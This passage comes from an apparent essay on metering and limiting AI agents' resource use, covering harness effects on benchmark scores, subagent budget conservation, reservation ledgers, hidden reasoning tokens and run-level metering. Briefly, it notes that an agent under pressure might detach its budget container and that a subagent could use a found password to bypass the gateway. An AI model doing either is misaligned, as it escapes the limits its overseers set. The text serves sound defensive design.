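Clark and Chalmers's principle does give a useful test of consistency. If a piece of work would count when the agent did it on its own hardware, it should still count when the agent moves it to another machine. The hardware rule fails this test, and so does the payment rule whenever the other machine costs nothing. But the principle gives less support for counting the work that went into stored results. Nobody counts all the training that gave the model its general knowledge as part of a single run. It would be inconsistent to count all the work behind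 a table of driving times merely because those facts were in a file rather than in the model.

### Moving a component across the line

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers divide every problem into an agent that acts and an environment that responds. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can often treat a pre-processing step as part of either. This choice changes the value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation.

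Suppose a route is worth 10 points when a bridge is open and 0 when it is closed, and the bridge is open half the time. A pre-processing step shrinks the camera image so much that the two cases look the same. We can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment without changing the equipment or its behaviour. If it belongs to the agent, the environment presents two situations, worth 10 and 0. If it belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single situation, worth 5 on average.

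Jiang is concerned with mathematical guarantees, since the same analysis can yield different bounds for equivalent descriptions of one problem. He analyzes a standard learning algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, in a way that keeps its assumptions and guarantees the same wherever the agent's boundary lies. Budget claims are rarely so independent of the boundary, but an accountant can test one by moving a component across the boundary and checking whether the claim still holds. The claim that the delivery agent used less than 2 million tokens is false if the subagent and the outside model count as part of the agent.

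A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much one such component can matter. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The model plays through a harness, the surrounding program that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The scores and costs below are for ARC Prize's semi-private set of games, at three of the six levels of reasoning effort it tested.

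| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the two runs also used different levels of effort. In a comparison where both runs used maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. The software that decides what a model can see of its earlier work is a pre-processing step much like Jiang's. Astra scored nearly 100% if that software counts as part of the agent, but if it counts as part of the test conditions, 62.7% is the fair score to compare with other companies' models, because the Standard harness runs every model the same way.

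ARC Prize treats the two scores as answers to separate questions and now labels each with its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% when both models used the Standard harness.

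The cost of the human players also depends on the boundary. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices. A person therefore costs about 19,000 times as much under the payment rule as under a rule that counts only the brain's energy, which is the human counterpart of the hardware rule.

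### One attempt or all of them

A budget also needs a time period. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

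Epoch AI, a research organisation, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved 5 problems across all the attempts. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The cost of solving an open problem could therefore be put at $218, the cost of the successful official attempt at problem 74. Dividing the cost of the official run by its 2 solutions gives about $10,000 per problem, and dividing the cost of all the attempts by 5 gives about $44,000. The $218 figure leaves out every failure, so it is of little use for deciding whether to pay for a new attempt. The other two include failures but cover different periods and set-ups. Epoch AI does not count the additional attempts towards Astra's score, which is right for a comparison in which every model had one attempt.

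Even the $300 limit needed correcting afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when they ran the test, so their meter used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. The correction removed one solution from the score because it had cost $405.

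The reported $20,000 is close to what the run would have cost if every failed attempt had stopped at $300. At the actual prices, 65 attempts that ran to the metered limit, plus the three that found solutions, come to between $36,000 and $38,000. The correction also couldn't recreate how Astra would have behaved under the right budget, because Astra paced its work using a budget tool that showed about $140 still available when it had really spent $300.

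The price limit also leaves some resources out. Astra could delegate to subagents, and it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and software for algebra and proof checking. Adamczewski and Bloom calculated costs from token counts, which don't include the work of writing those papers or the software's processing. These omissions have little effect on the comparison, because every model had the same library and tools and none had a network connection. They matter more for estimating what it takes to solve an open problem from scratch.

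Figures from different tests are harder to compare, even when they come from the same organisation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another test on unsolved problems, in which a model gets four attempts at each problem and a million output tokens per attempt. That budget doesn't limit input tokens, and four attempts give a model more chances than one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also lists the problems that anyone has solved since August, with or without AI, which came to 17 of the 68 by 29 October. This count is useful for following progress in mathematics, but it doesn't measure what a single system can do within a set budget.

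### Matching the rule to the purpose

For controlling costs, the payment rule is enough if it covers every bill the run causes, including those that arrive after the agent has stopped. In the delivery run, that means $68 for the outside model, the dispatcher and the simulation, plus the cost of the agent's own model and machine. The firm can ignore the idle server until another department needs it. Costs also have to add up across agents, so the firm should charge each bill to only one agent. IFRS 10's single controller is a good precedent for this.

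The request rule works well for comparing agents inside a sealed environment, where researchers can record everything an agent starts. They can give every agent the same stored materials instead of assigning those materials a value. The published result should state the budget, the harness and the number of attempts, since the ARC Prize and Epoch AI results show that the harness and the number of attempts can change the outcome. If the agents have open network connections, identical budgets no longer guarantee the same resources, because one agent may find free help that another doesn't.

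To limit what an agent can bring about, a principal should count anything that falls under either the request rule or the control rule as the agent's. The request rule covers work that the agent starts and then gives up control of. The control rule covers machines and programs that somebody else started but the agent can now direct. It makes sense to keep the word "stop" in the control rule here, even though IFRS 10 would exclude a right that only protects its holder, because an agent that can end somebody's work may be able to direct that work by threatening to end it.

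Double counting does less harm when the purpose is to limit what agents can do. If two agents can both direct the same server, either could use all of it, so the principal has reason to count the whole server toward each agent's limit. Counting too much may stop a useful job early, but counting too little lets an agent do more than the principal meant to allow. A principal who also wants to control costs may need a separate limit for that.

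Under the combined request and control rules, the delivery agent would have reached its limit of 2 million tokens with 100,000 tokens of work left. It had also used 0.8 of its one machine-hour, which would have left at most 12 minutes for the subagent's server and the simulation together. The ledger would still omit the 50 machine-hours used to produce the table of driving times, because another team did that work before the run began and the agent didn't request it.

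## Charging for processes and subagents that the agent starts

The subagent on the firm's idle server should be the delivery agent's simplest outside resource to charge for, because the agent starts it and the firm owns the machine. Operating systems had a version of this problem long before language-model agents, since a program can cause a computer to do a lot of work that the program doesn't do itself.

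### Work charged to the wrong account

A process is a running program. Most operating systems isolate processes from one another and charge processor time and memory to them. In *Resource Containers* (1999), Banga, Druschel and Mogul argued that the unit to isolate and the unit to charge are often different. Their main example is a web server. When a message arrives from the network, the kernel (the core of the operating system) interrupts whatever is running in order to handle it. Most systems at the time charged this work to the process that happened to be running, or to no process.

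Per-process accounts also didn't match individual connections or requests. One server process might handle thousands of connections, and the system didn't record how much each one used. The server might also start a separate program, with its own account, to build a page on demand, such as a list of search results. A single request could therefore involve two processes and the kernel, with no account that covered all three.

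Their solution was the resource container, an account for a single activity such as serving one connection. Despite the name, it doesn't isolate programs the way a rented container on a server does. It works as follows:

1. The server creates a resource container when a connection opens.
2. The server binds a thread, which is a sequence of instructions within a process, to that container. The kernel charges the container for whatever the thread uses. When the thread turns to another connection, the server binds it to another container.
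3. The kernel matches each network message to its container as early as possible and charges the work of handling the message there.
4. If the server starts a program to build a page, it passes the container on, so the program's work goes on the same account.

Resource containers can have children, and a limit on a parent covers all its children together. An administrator can therefore limit a whole web server without knowing how it divides up its work.

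Banga and colleagues built this into a version of Digital UNIX. In one experiment, each page-building program needed about two seconds of processor time. On the unmodified system, running four of these programs at once left the main server with 40% of the processor, and it delivered stored pages at 44% of its maximum rate. The researchers then put all the page-building programs under one parent container, limited to 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The programs kept almost exactly to these limits, and the delivery rate stayed nearly constant as the number of programs rose from one to five.

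They also tested a system that charged network work to the right process but had no resource containers. It delivered stored pages even more slowly than the unmodified system, whose accounting errors had given the main server slightly more than an equal share of the processor. Accurate charging didn't protect the server, because each new program still received its own share. Similarly, an agent whose subagents each get a new allowance can increase its resources by starting more of them, even if all their usage is measured accurately.

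The accounting added little overhead. Creating a resource container took 2.36 microseconds, while serving a request took 338. In an informal test with three guest servers on one machine, each server's total processor time matched its assigned share.

The design would be risky for agents because a process can change or remove a resource container's parent, and a container whose parent disappears is left without one. Banga and colleagues note that a practical version would need rules about who may make these changes, which they leave out for lack of space. An ordinary web server is unlikely to try to escape its parent's limit, but an agent under pressure to finish a task might. A subagent's account therefore has to stay attached even if the subagent or the agent tries to detach it, or if the agent stops first, as the delivery agent did while its traffic simulation kept running.

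*TORPEDO*, by McDonough, Gao and colleagues, found that the containers cloud services use today can still cause work that the system does not charge to them.

### The conservation rule

The limits on parents and children carry over to agents, with tokens or dollars in place of processor shares. Under the conservation rule, what an agent uses itself plus what it allots to its subagents never exceeds its own budget:

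*c* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

Here *B* is the agent's budget for one resource, *c* is its own use, and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the budgets of its *k* subagents. The rule must hold for each resource separately and for every agent in the tree.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tree of agents that follows this rule stays within the top agent's budget. The proof starts with agents that have no subagents, each of which uses at most its own budget. The agent above them uses *c* itself, and its subagents use at most *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, so under the rule they use at most *B* together. The same step works at each higher level. The result covers only a single tree, so agents with separate budgets can still pool their work.

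In their example, a parent has 500,000 tokens and gives its three subagents 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000. That leaves 340,000 for the parent's own use. If the subagent with 100,000 tokens uses 60,000 itself, it can give up to 40,000 to its own subagents. This doesn't change the parent's account, because the parent was already charged the full 100,000.

The term *c*, the parent's own use, is easy to forget. Without it, the rule would only require the subagents' budgets to fit within the parent's. An agent with 500,000 tokens could use them all and still start a subagent with 500,000, which could do the same. A chain of ten agents could then use 5 million tokens without any agent breaking the rule.

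The example also shows why the rule has to leave the parent some of every resource. The budgets cover six resources, and the three subagents together receive all of the parent's 30 iterations and 100 calls. Under the rule as Talluri and colleagues define it, the parent couldn't take a step of its own, even though it would still have 340,000 unallotted tokens.

Their system checks the budgets before any model runs, so it can reject a plan that breaks the rule without using any resources on it. However, the proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. If the amounts vary, the guarantee applies only to the expected total, although their paper sketches a way to show that large overruns are unlikely. The length of a language model's answer does vary, so a system also has to enforce the budgets during the run.

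### Contracts between agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) enforces budgets this way. The paper opens with a report of a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition.

An agent contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits and duration, along with what counts as success and what ends the contract early. An agent that delegates work writes a subcontract and allocates part of its own resources to it. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the total for coordination and unexpected costs. When a subagent finishes, its unused resources return to a shared pool.

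The system shows agents their remaining budget but doesn't rely on them to respect the limit. After each action, a monitor outside the agent adds up what the agent has used and halts it if it has exceeded a limit.

Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics, with one agent to gather material, another to analyse it and another to write the report. The three agents' budgets could add up to at most 100,000 tokens, and they stayed within this total in all 50 trials. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

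These results are compatible because the 50 successes were about how much the agents were allotted, and the overrun was about how much one of them used. If the budgets had totaled the full 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the run would have used 116,000.

Ye and Tan don't say how many calls the overrun took, but they explain why their monitor can't prevent overruns. It receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't limit the current one. The problem grows with the number of agents, because each may be in the middle of an expensive call when the shared budget runs out.

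In another of their experiments, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a contract and 34,606 without one. The success rate was 52.9% with a contract and 60.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The contract's 50,000-token budget alone can't explain the reduction in tokens, because it was well above the average use even without a contract. The contract also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three, and the agents were told what they had left.

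### Reserving before spending

To prevent a call from exceeding the budget, a system can reserve the most that the call could use before starting it. If the remaining budget can't cover the reservation, the call doesn't run. When a call ends, the system settles the reservation by charging for what the call actually used and returning the rest to the budget.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tests a reservation scheme and catalogues 63 budget overruns from public reports. Khan looked at 21 agent-software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each had at least 1,000 stars from users who liked it or wanted to follow it, and either a setting for limiting cost or tokens, or a fault report with runaway cost in its title.

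Khan searched the projects' reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", recorded 167 candidates and kept 110. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150.

The most common cause was a loop of repeated attempts, which accounted for 27 of the 110 cases. Delegation to several agents accounted for 11. These counts are rough because the two people who sorted the cases by cause agreed only moderately.

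The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software. It doesn't show how common they are, because Khan chose the projects partly for having such reports, and the reports don't show how many runs stayed within budget. In a further sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for budget problems, 12 had relevant reports, so the pattern is less likely to come only from how Khan chose the projects. But a project counts among the 12 if it has even one relevant report, however many of its runs stayed within budget.

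In the test of the reservation scheme, a parent agent has a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and starts three subagents at once. Each subagent makes one call that costs 23 units, but the system doesn't know this in advance and estimates the cost at 31 units.

| How the children share the budget | Budget | Children that ran | Units spent | Runs that overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
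| Shared counter, unguarded | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally beforehand | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally beforehand | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the unguarded counter, each child checks the budget before its call and records its usage afterwards. All three check before any of them records its usage, so each finds 60 units available and goes ahead. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on the order in which parallel steps happen.

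A lock lets only one child at a time check the counter and make a reservation. The first child reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, and the other two are refused. This is safe but wasteful, because the second child could also have run if it had waited for the first to settle at 23 units, which would have left 37 available.

Splitting the budget beforehand also prevents the race, but with 60 units each child gets only 20, less than its estimate, so none of them runs. Khan wrote this version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same budget twice. The lock works just as well if the programmer remembers to use it, but Khan argues for Rust because the faulty version won't compile even if the programmer forgets.

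Khan calls the contrast between 30 of 30 and 0 of 30 runs a demonstration of a mechanism rather than a statistical result. The model ran at its most predictable setting, so the 30 runs were close to repeats of one run. Overspending occurred because three calls at 23 units each use 69 units, which exceeds the budget of 60. The same unguarded counter caused no overspending with a budget of 69 or 100, so a team that tests its agents only with generous budgets might never notice the fault.

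Reservations also depend on good estimates. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call ends up costing, which ties up budget that other agents could use. Asking the provider to count tokens brings the ratio close to one but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Estimates that are too low are worse, because the call can exceed its reservation. Khan's guarantee therefore excludes models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

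### When a charge is uncertain

Returning a call's or subagent's unused budget is safe only if the system has confirmed that the work has ended. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example where this confirmation is missing. A principal authorises two payments, and a coordinating agent allots one each to workers A and B, following the conservation rule. B makes its payment. A requests its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator's software eventually treats A as failed and takes back its allotment. B uses that allotment to make another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments when the principal authorised only two.

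The table compares this with a ledger that doesn't return the unit.

| Event | With a refund: units left | With a refund: payments made | Without a refund: available, held, spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| A requests a payment and the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| The software stops waiting for A | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
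| B tries to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0, 1, 1 (refused) |
| A's payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 2 |

Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the software still can't distinguish between a request from A that the payment service never received and one that it accepted but hasn't answered yet. A refund is correct in the first case but allows an extra payment in the second.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain charge on the books. Their ledger puts every unit of the budget in exactly one of six categories:

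available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit in transit is moving from one agent to another, and neither can use it. A reserved unit covers a request that, according to the ledger, the agent hasn't yet sent. Once the agent may have sent the request, the system quarantines the unit until the outcome is known. Committed units have been used. The system has written off forfeited units and will never reuse them.

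A unit can leave quarantine in three ways. If the service confirms the payment with an authenticated receipt, the unit becomes committed. If the service proves that the payment didn't happen and never will, the unit becomes available again. If neither proof ever arrives, the system can forfeit the unit.

The fact that a payment hasn't happened yet doesn't prove that it never will, because A's request might still be on its way. Every request to the outside must pass through a gateway, where the system can record, price or refuse it. To rule out the payment, the gateway first has to block the old request in case it arrives later. Each request also carries a unique key, so if A sends the same request again, the gateway returns the original outcome instead of paying twice. The key can't stop two different requests from spending the same unit, so each unit also has to belong to only one agent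 at a time.

The same requirement matters when branches of a tree merge. Suppose two subagents pass their results to a common reviewer, and each also passes on a claim to the same 10,000 tokens from their parent. A system that added up the claims would give the reviewer 20,000 tokens, though only 10,000 exist. Zhu and Wang's system combines budgets only after checking that they share no units.

This caution can leave part of a budget unused. If A's payment service never responds, the principal who authorised two payments may get only one. An agent that loses its connection to the others can keep using the units it already holds but may be unable to get more. A principal may gladly accept this for payments, because an extra payment can be hard to reverse. But if the budget is for tokens on an idle server, an occasional overrun may do less harm than a stalled job.

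Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within the budget if their assumptions hold. They also tested the design by using software to search a limited range of possible event orders, and by running two processes and crashing them at awkward moments. When they deliberately introduced a refund after a timeout, their checks caught the error. They haven't tested the design in production. They assume that the gateway can keep every charge within the amount reserved for it, so their proof doesn't cover the open-ended model calls that Ye and Tan's monitor can't limit.

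### What the gateway has to cover

These schemes all assume that every use of resources passes through a gateway. On a single computer, the kernel is that gateway, since a program can't use the processor or the network without it. Zhu and Wang state the gateway assumption explicitly and exclude any resources that an agent uses with its own credentials or through a hidden channel. Ye and Tan's monitor can count only the actions that it intercepts. Khan's compiler checks the program that contains the budget, but not another program that calls the model directly.

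If some resource use bypasses the gateway, the conservation rule still appears to hold, because a balanced ledger shows that the recorded use is consistent but not that all use was recorded. Suppose a subagent finds the password for another department's model account in a shared file and uses that account for half its work. The ledger still balances, with every recorded unit in the right category, because nobody issued or charged units for that work.

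For subagents inside one organisation, the principal can make the assumption much more plausible. The gateway can hold all the passwords, so an agent can reach a model only through it. The agent can also start a subagent by sending a request to the gateway, which opens an account under the agent's own before the subagent runs. This is harder to extend to what another company's service does in response to a call, since the call would have to include the budget and the company would have to respect it.

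If a subagent spends an hour sorting delivery addresses locally, without calling a model, a gateway that handles only outside requests records nothing. The operating system does record the processor time, and resource containers show how it can charge that time to the right agent. A principal who limits both tokens and machine-hours therefore needs a meter in front of every model and on every machine where a subagent can run, all linked to the same tree of accounts.

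### The delivery agent's subagents

Suppose the delivery agent starts five subagents instead of one, runs them on idle servers, and gives each the routes for eight vans. Each subagent processes 0.6 million tokens, so the entry for subagents is 3.0 million. With the agent's own 1.2 million, the run has used 4.2 million tokens, more than twice its budget of 2 million.

If the agent needs 1.2 million tokens for itself, the conservation rule leaves 800,000 for subagents. That is enough for one subagent at 600,000, or for five at 160,000 each, about a quarter of what each one used. The machine-hour limit is tighter still, since the 12 minutes left allow 2.4 minutes for each of the five servers.

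The agent also has to set aside its own share before it delegates. If it starts the subagents after using only 0.2 million tokens, the ledger shows 1.8 million available. Allocations for three subagents would take up all of that, leaving the agent no tokens to combine their routes into a plan. If all five subagents checked an unguarded counter at the same moment, each would find 1.8 million tokens available, and all five would start.

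If one of the servers stops responding, the firm can't assume that the subagent on it has stopped. It should keep all 600,000 tokens charged to the agent's budget until it has shut the server down and read its log. If the log shows that the subagent used 350,000 tokens, the firm can return the other 250,000.

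## Charging for other models and outside services

If one of the firm's idle servers stops responding, the firm can shut it down and read its log, but it can't do this with another company's server. When the delivery agent calls an outside model, the firm's gateway records only the request and the reply. The firm depends on the provider to report what happens in between.

### What a caller can see

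A caller usually sees the answer, the delay, the number of tokens and the price. The token count can include text that the caller never receives. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often return only a summary of those steps. These hidden tokens "are billed as output tokens", according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In the paper's sample call, the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of a few hundred.

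Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, found that four OpenAI models used between 25 and 46 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of the answer. At least 96% of the output was therefore invisible to the caller, and a gateway that measured only the text of the replies would miss it.

The caller also can't see how large the model is, whether the provider made several attempts and returned the best one, or whether other models did part of the work. How long the reply takes is only a rough check on the computation used. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 80 seconds to write 8,000, but the request may also have waited in a queue, and ten attempts in parallel take no longer than one.

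Sun and colleagues worry that providers could exploit this. They write a provider's gain from misreporting as

*P* = (*T*′*t* + *C*′*c*) − (*T t*₀ + *C c*₀)

where *T*′ and *C*′ are the reported numbers of tokens and tool calls, and *t* and *c* are the unit values of the model and tools the provider advertises. *T*, *C*, *t*₀ and *c*₀ are the true numbers and the values of what the provider really used. Suppose a provider bills 8,000 tokens at $50 per million, which comes to $0.40. If it really produced 6,000 tokens with a model worth $25 per million, the fair charge was $0.15 and the gain is $0.25. The caller knows only the terms in the first bracket. The formula describes an incentive and isn't evidence that any provider misreports.

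Outside audits offer limited help in detecting inflated token counts. *CoIn* (2025) proposed an audit that detected them in up to 94.7% of cases, but *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a provider could evade it by reusing or fabricating reasoning, because the provider still controlled the evidence.

This research is mostly about overcharging, which makes an agent appear to use more than it did. For a principal who wants to limit what an agent can bring about, the opposite error, in which a provider does work it doesn't bill, is worse. Sakana Fugu, a service from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a language model trained to direct a team of other companies' models. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), users call it as if it were a single model. Under the pay-as-you-go prices in *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, Sakana AI charges a single rate per token for a request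 to the standard version, that of the top model involved, even if several models work on it. The company reports tokens and cost for each request, but a customer can't tell from the rate how many models worked on it.

### Three ways to charge for a call

Suppose the delivery agent now calls a larger model 40 times, once for each van, at $0.50 a call. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, $0.50 pays for 10,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The firm could charge the agent in dollars, tokens, or estimated computation. The estimates below use the rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter for every token, with two guesses at the model's size.

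| Charge | One call | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $0.50 | $20 |
| Tokens reported | 18,000 | 720,000 |
| Computation, if the model has 100 billion active parameters | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| Computation, if it has 1 trillion | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations |

The outside model processed fewer tokens than the 1.2 million the agent processed itself, but it probably used far more computation. If the agent's own model has 10 billion active parameters, processing those 1.2 million tokens took 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the 40 calls to the outside model took 6 to 60 times as many.

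The firm needs only the $20 figure to control costs. Tokens are better for comparing runs that call the same model, since token counts don't change when the provider changes its prices. Computation would be the most relevant measure for limiting what the agent can bring about, but in this case the estimate varies tenfold depending on a number the firm doesn't know.

The firm could instead give each outside model a weight in advance. If one token from the larger model counted as ten of the agent's own, the 40 calls would use 7.2 million tokens and exceed the 2 million limit by themselves. The weight would be a guess, but the firm would apply the same guess to every run. Without weights, the ledger now totals 4.92 million tokens: 1.2 million for the agent, 3.0 million for its five subagents and 720,000 for the outside model.

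### Subsidised, flat-rate and free services

A charge based on price limits the agent's use of computation only if the price rises and falls with the computation used. When a provider lowers its prices, as OpenAI did for Luna, the agent's budget buys more work. A provider that wants more customers can also sell below cost for a while.

Flat rates weaken the connection further. Sakana AI's subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, and the two larger plans allow 10 and 20 times as much use as the smallest. The same work costs half as much on the larger plans if the customer uses the whole allowance. Requests within the allowance add nothing to the bill, so an agent with a dollar budget and access to such a subscription could use up a month's allowance in one night at a recorded cost of zero.

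The firm could divide the monthly fee among the requests. On the $200 plan, each request would cost $2 if the agents made 100 and $0.20 if they made 1,000. But the firm learns the number of requests only at the end of the month, too late to stop a run, and each request looks cheaper as the agents make more of them. Some companies sell credits instead. Sun and colleagues list one agent service that charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks, and note that users can rarely work out what a single task cost.

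A dollar limit can restrict the use of free services only if the firm records each call at an assumed price, such as the list price of a comparable paid model. Choosing the comparable model takes judgement, but even a poor choice makes the call count toward the limit. The firm's accountant should keep these notional charges separate from the real bills, because the firm will never have to pay them.

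### Small models that direct larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve problems by directing other models, including GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. They rewarded the small model for answering correctly, keeping costs and delays low, and following users' preferences about which tools to use.

They tested the result, Orchestrator-8B, on three sets of tasks. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions, and they used only those without images. FRAMES contains questions that take several Wikipedia articles to answer, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecoms, shops and airlines. "Basic tools" in the table are web and local search, a program for running code, and functions such as looking up a flight. The costs are averages per task for Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

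| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 |

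Su and colleagues started from the model Qwen3-8B. Before they trained it, access to other models raised its score on the exam from 4.7% to 30.6% and its cost from 1.3 to 27.6 cents. A budget that covered only Qwen3-8B's own computation would leave out most of the resources that produced the improvement.

Training then improved the scores and cut the cost by two thirds, largely because the small model learned when it didn't need the most expensive help. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task across the three tests, compared with 6.0 times for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, because it tended to pass work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

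Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 is small and depends partly on the set-up. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. Orchestrator-8B's score also depends on which models are available to help it. When Su and colleagues replaced these with models not used in its training, its score on the exam fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents.

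Su and colleagues calculated the cost of input and output tokens at list prices, using the hosting company Together AI's prices for models that anyone can download and run. An average task also involved 0.7 web searches, 1.8 searches of a local index and 0.8 uses of the code-running program. The researchers don't mention including search fees, machine time or the cost of training Orchestrator-8B.

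Even for tokens, the dollar cost depends on the price list. With another hosting company's prices, Orchestrator-8B cost 7.5 cents instead of 9.2, and its scores changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Its training covered varying prices, so it may have chosen slightly different helpers, but an 18% lower dollar cost doesn't necessarily mean 18% less computation.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *SciOrch* with scientific questions that often require reading figures. They trained another model with 8 billion parameters to split up each question and send the parts to commercial models. It answered 56.66% of 240 questions correctly, 3.74 percentage points more than Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model they tested. The difference is nine questions, so chance may account for some of it.

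The whole test cost $10.42 in calls to the commercial models, or about 4.3 cents per question. If the small model ran on the researchers' own hardware, that figure leaves out its computation. The hardware rule would instead leave out the commercial models, a much larger omission because they do most of the computation.

Guo and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. In an early experiment, they also penalised the cost of calls, but this produced no meaningful savings. Su and colleagues got large savings from a reward that included cost. Such training can therefore work, but a principal can't rely on it instead of setting a limit.

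Fugu is a commercial version of this arrangement, and it still depends on the models in its pool (The Decoder, 2026). When an agent calls Fugu, the request rule therefore also has to cover the models that Fugu calls, whose use the agent's principal can't observe.

### Metering by key and metering by run

Providers identify a paying customer by a key, a kind of password sent with each request. Spending limits usually apply to a key or a team for a month. Microsoft explains in a 2026 description of its system TokenOps that such a limit doesn't control a single run, because it applies to a total that includes other runs. One run can waste a lot of money before the total reaches the limit. A run can also use several keys. If an agent has three keys with a limit of $10 each, it can spend $9 on each key, or $27 in total, without reaching any limit.

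Repeated attempts are especially easy to miss. If the delivery agent made each of its 40 calls three times because the first answers were weak, the bill would rise from $20 to $60. Each call would still cost the usual $0.50, so a gateway that checks requests one at a time would not block any of them for being too expensive.

TokenOps attaches the same run identifier to every call that belongs to a run, whichever subagent, key or provider the call uses. A small program around each model or tool then works as follows:

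1. Before a call, it reads how much the run has spent.
2. It allows the call, makes it cheaper or refuses it, according to fixed rules. At about 80% of the budget, for example, it switches to a cheaper model.
3. After the call, it adds the true cost to a ledger shared by the whole run.

The shared ledger fixed a fault in Microsoft's own test system. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes with a common limit of $2, but each process kept its own count from zero, so together they could spend $4 while each stayed within its limit. The run identifier alone hadn't prevented this. The conservation rule would have, because the two agents' allowances added up to twice the budget.

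By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared one after the call. This is faster than checking the shared count each time, but parallel calls can go ahead on an outdated count, much like the subagents in Khan's unguarded test. A principal who needs a firm limit has to choose the stricter setting, which adds a network request before every call.

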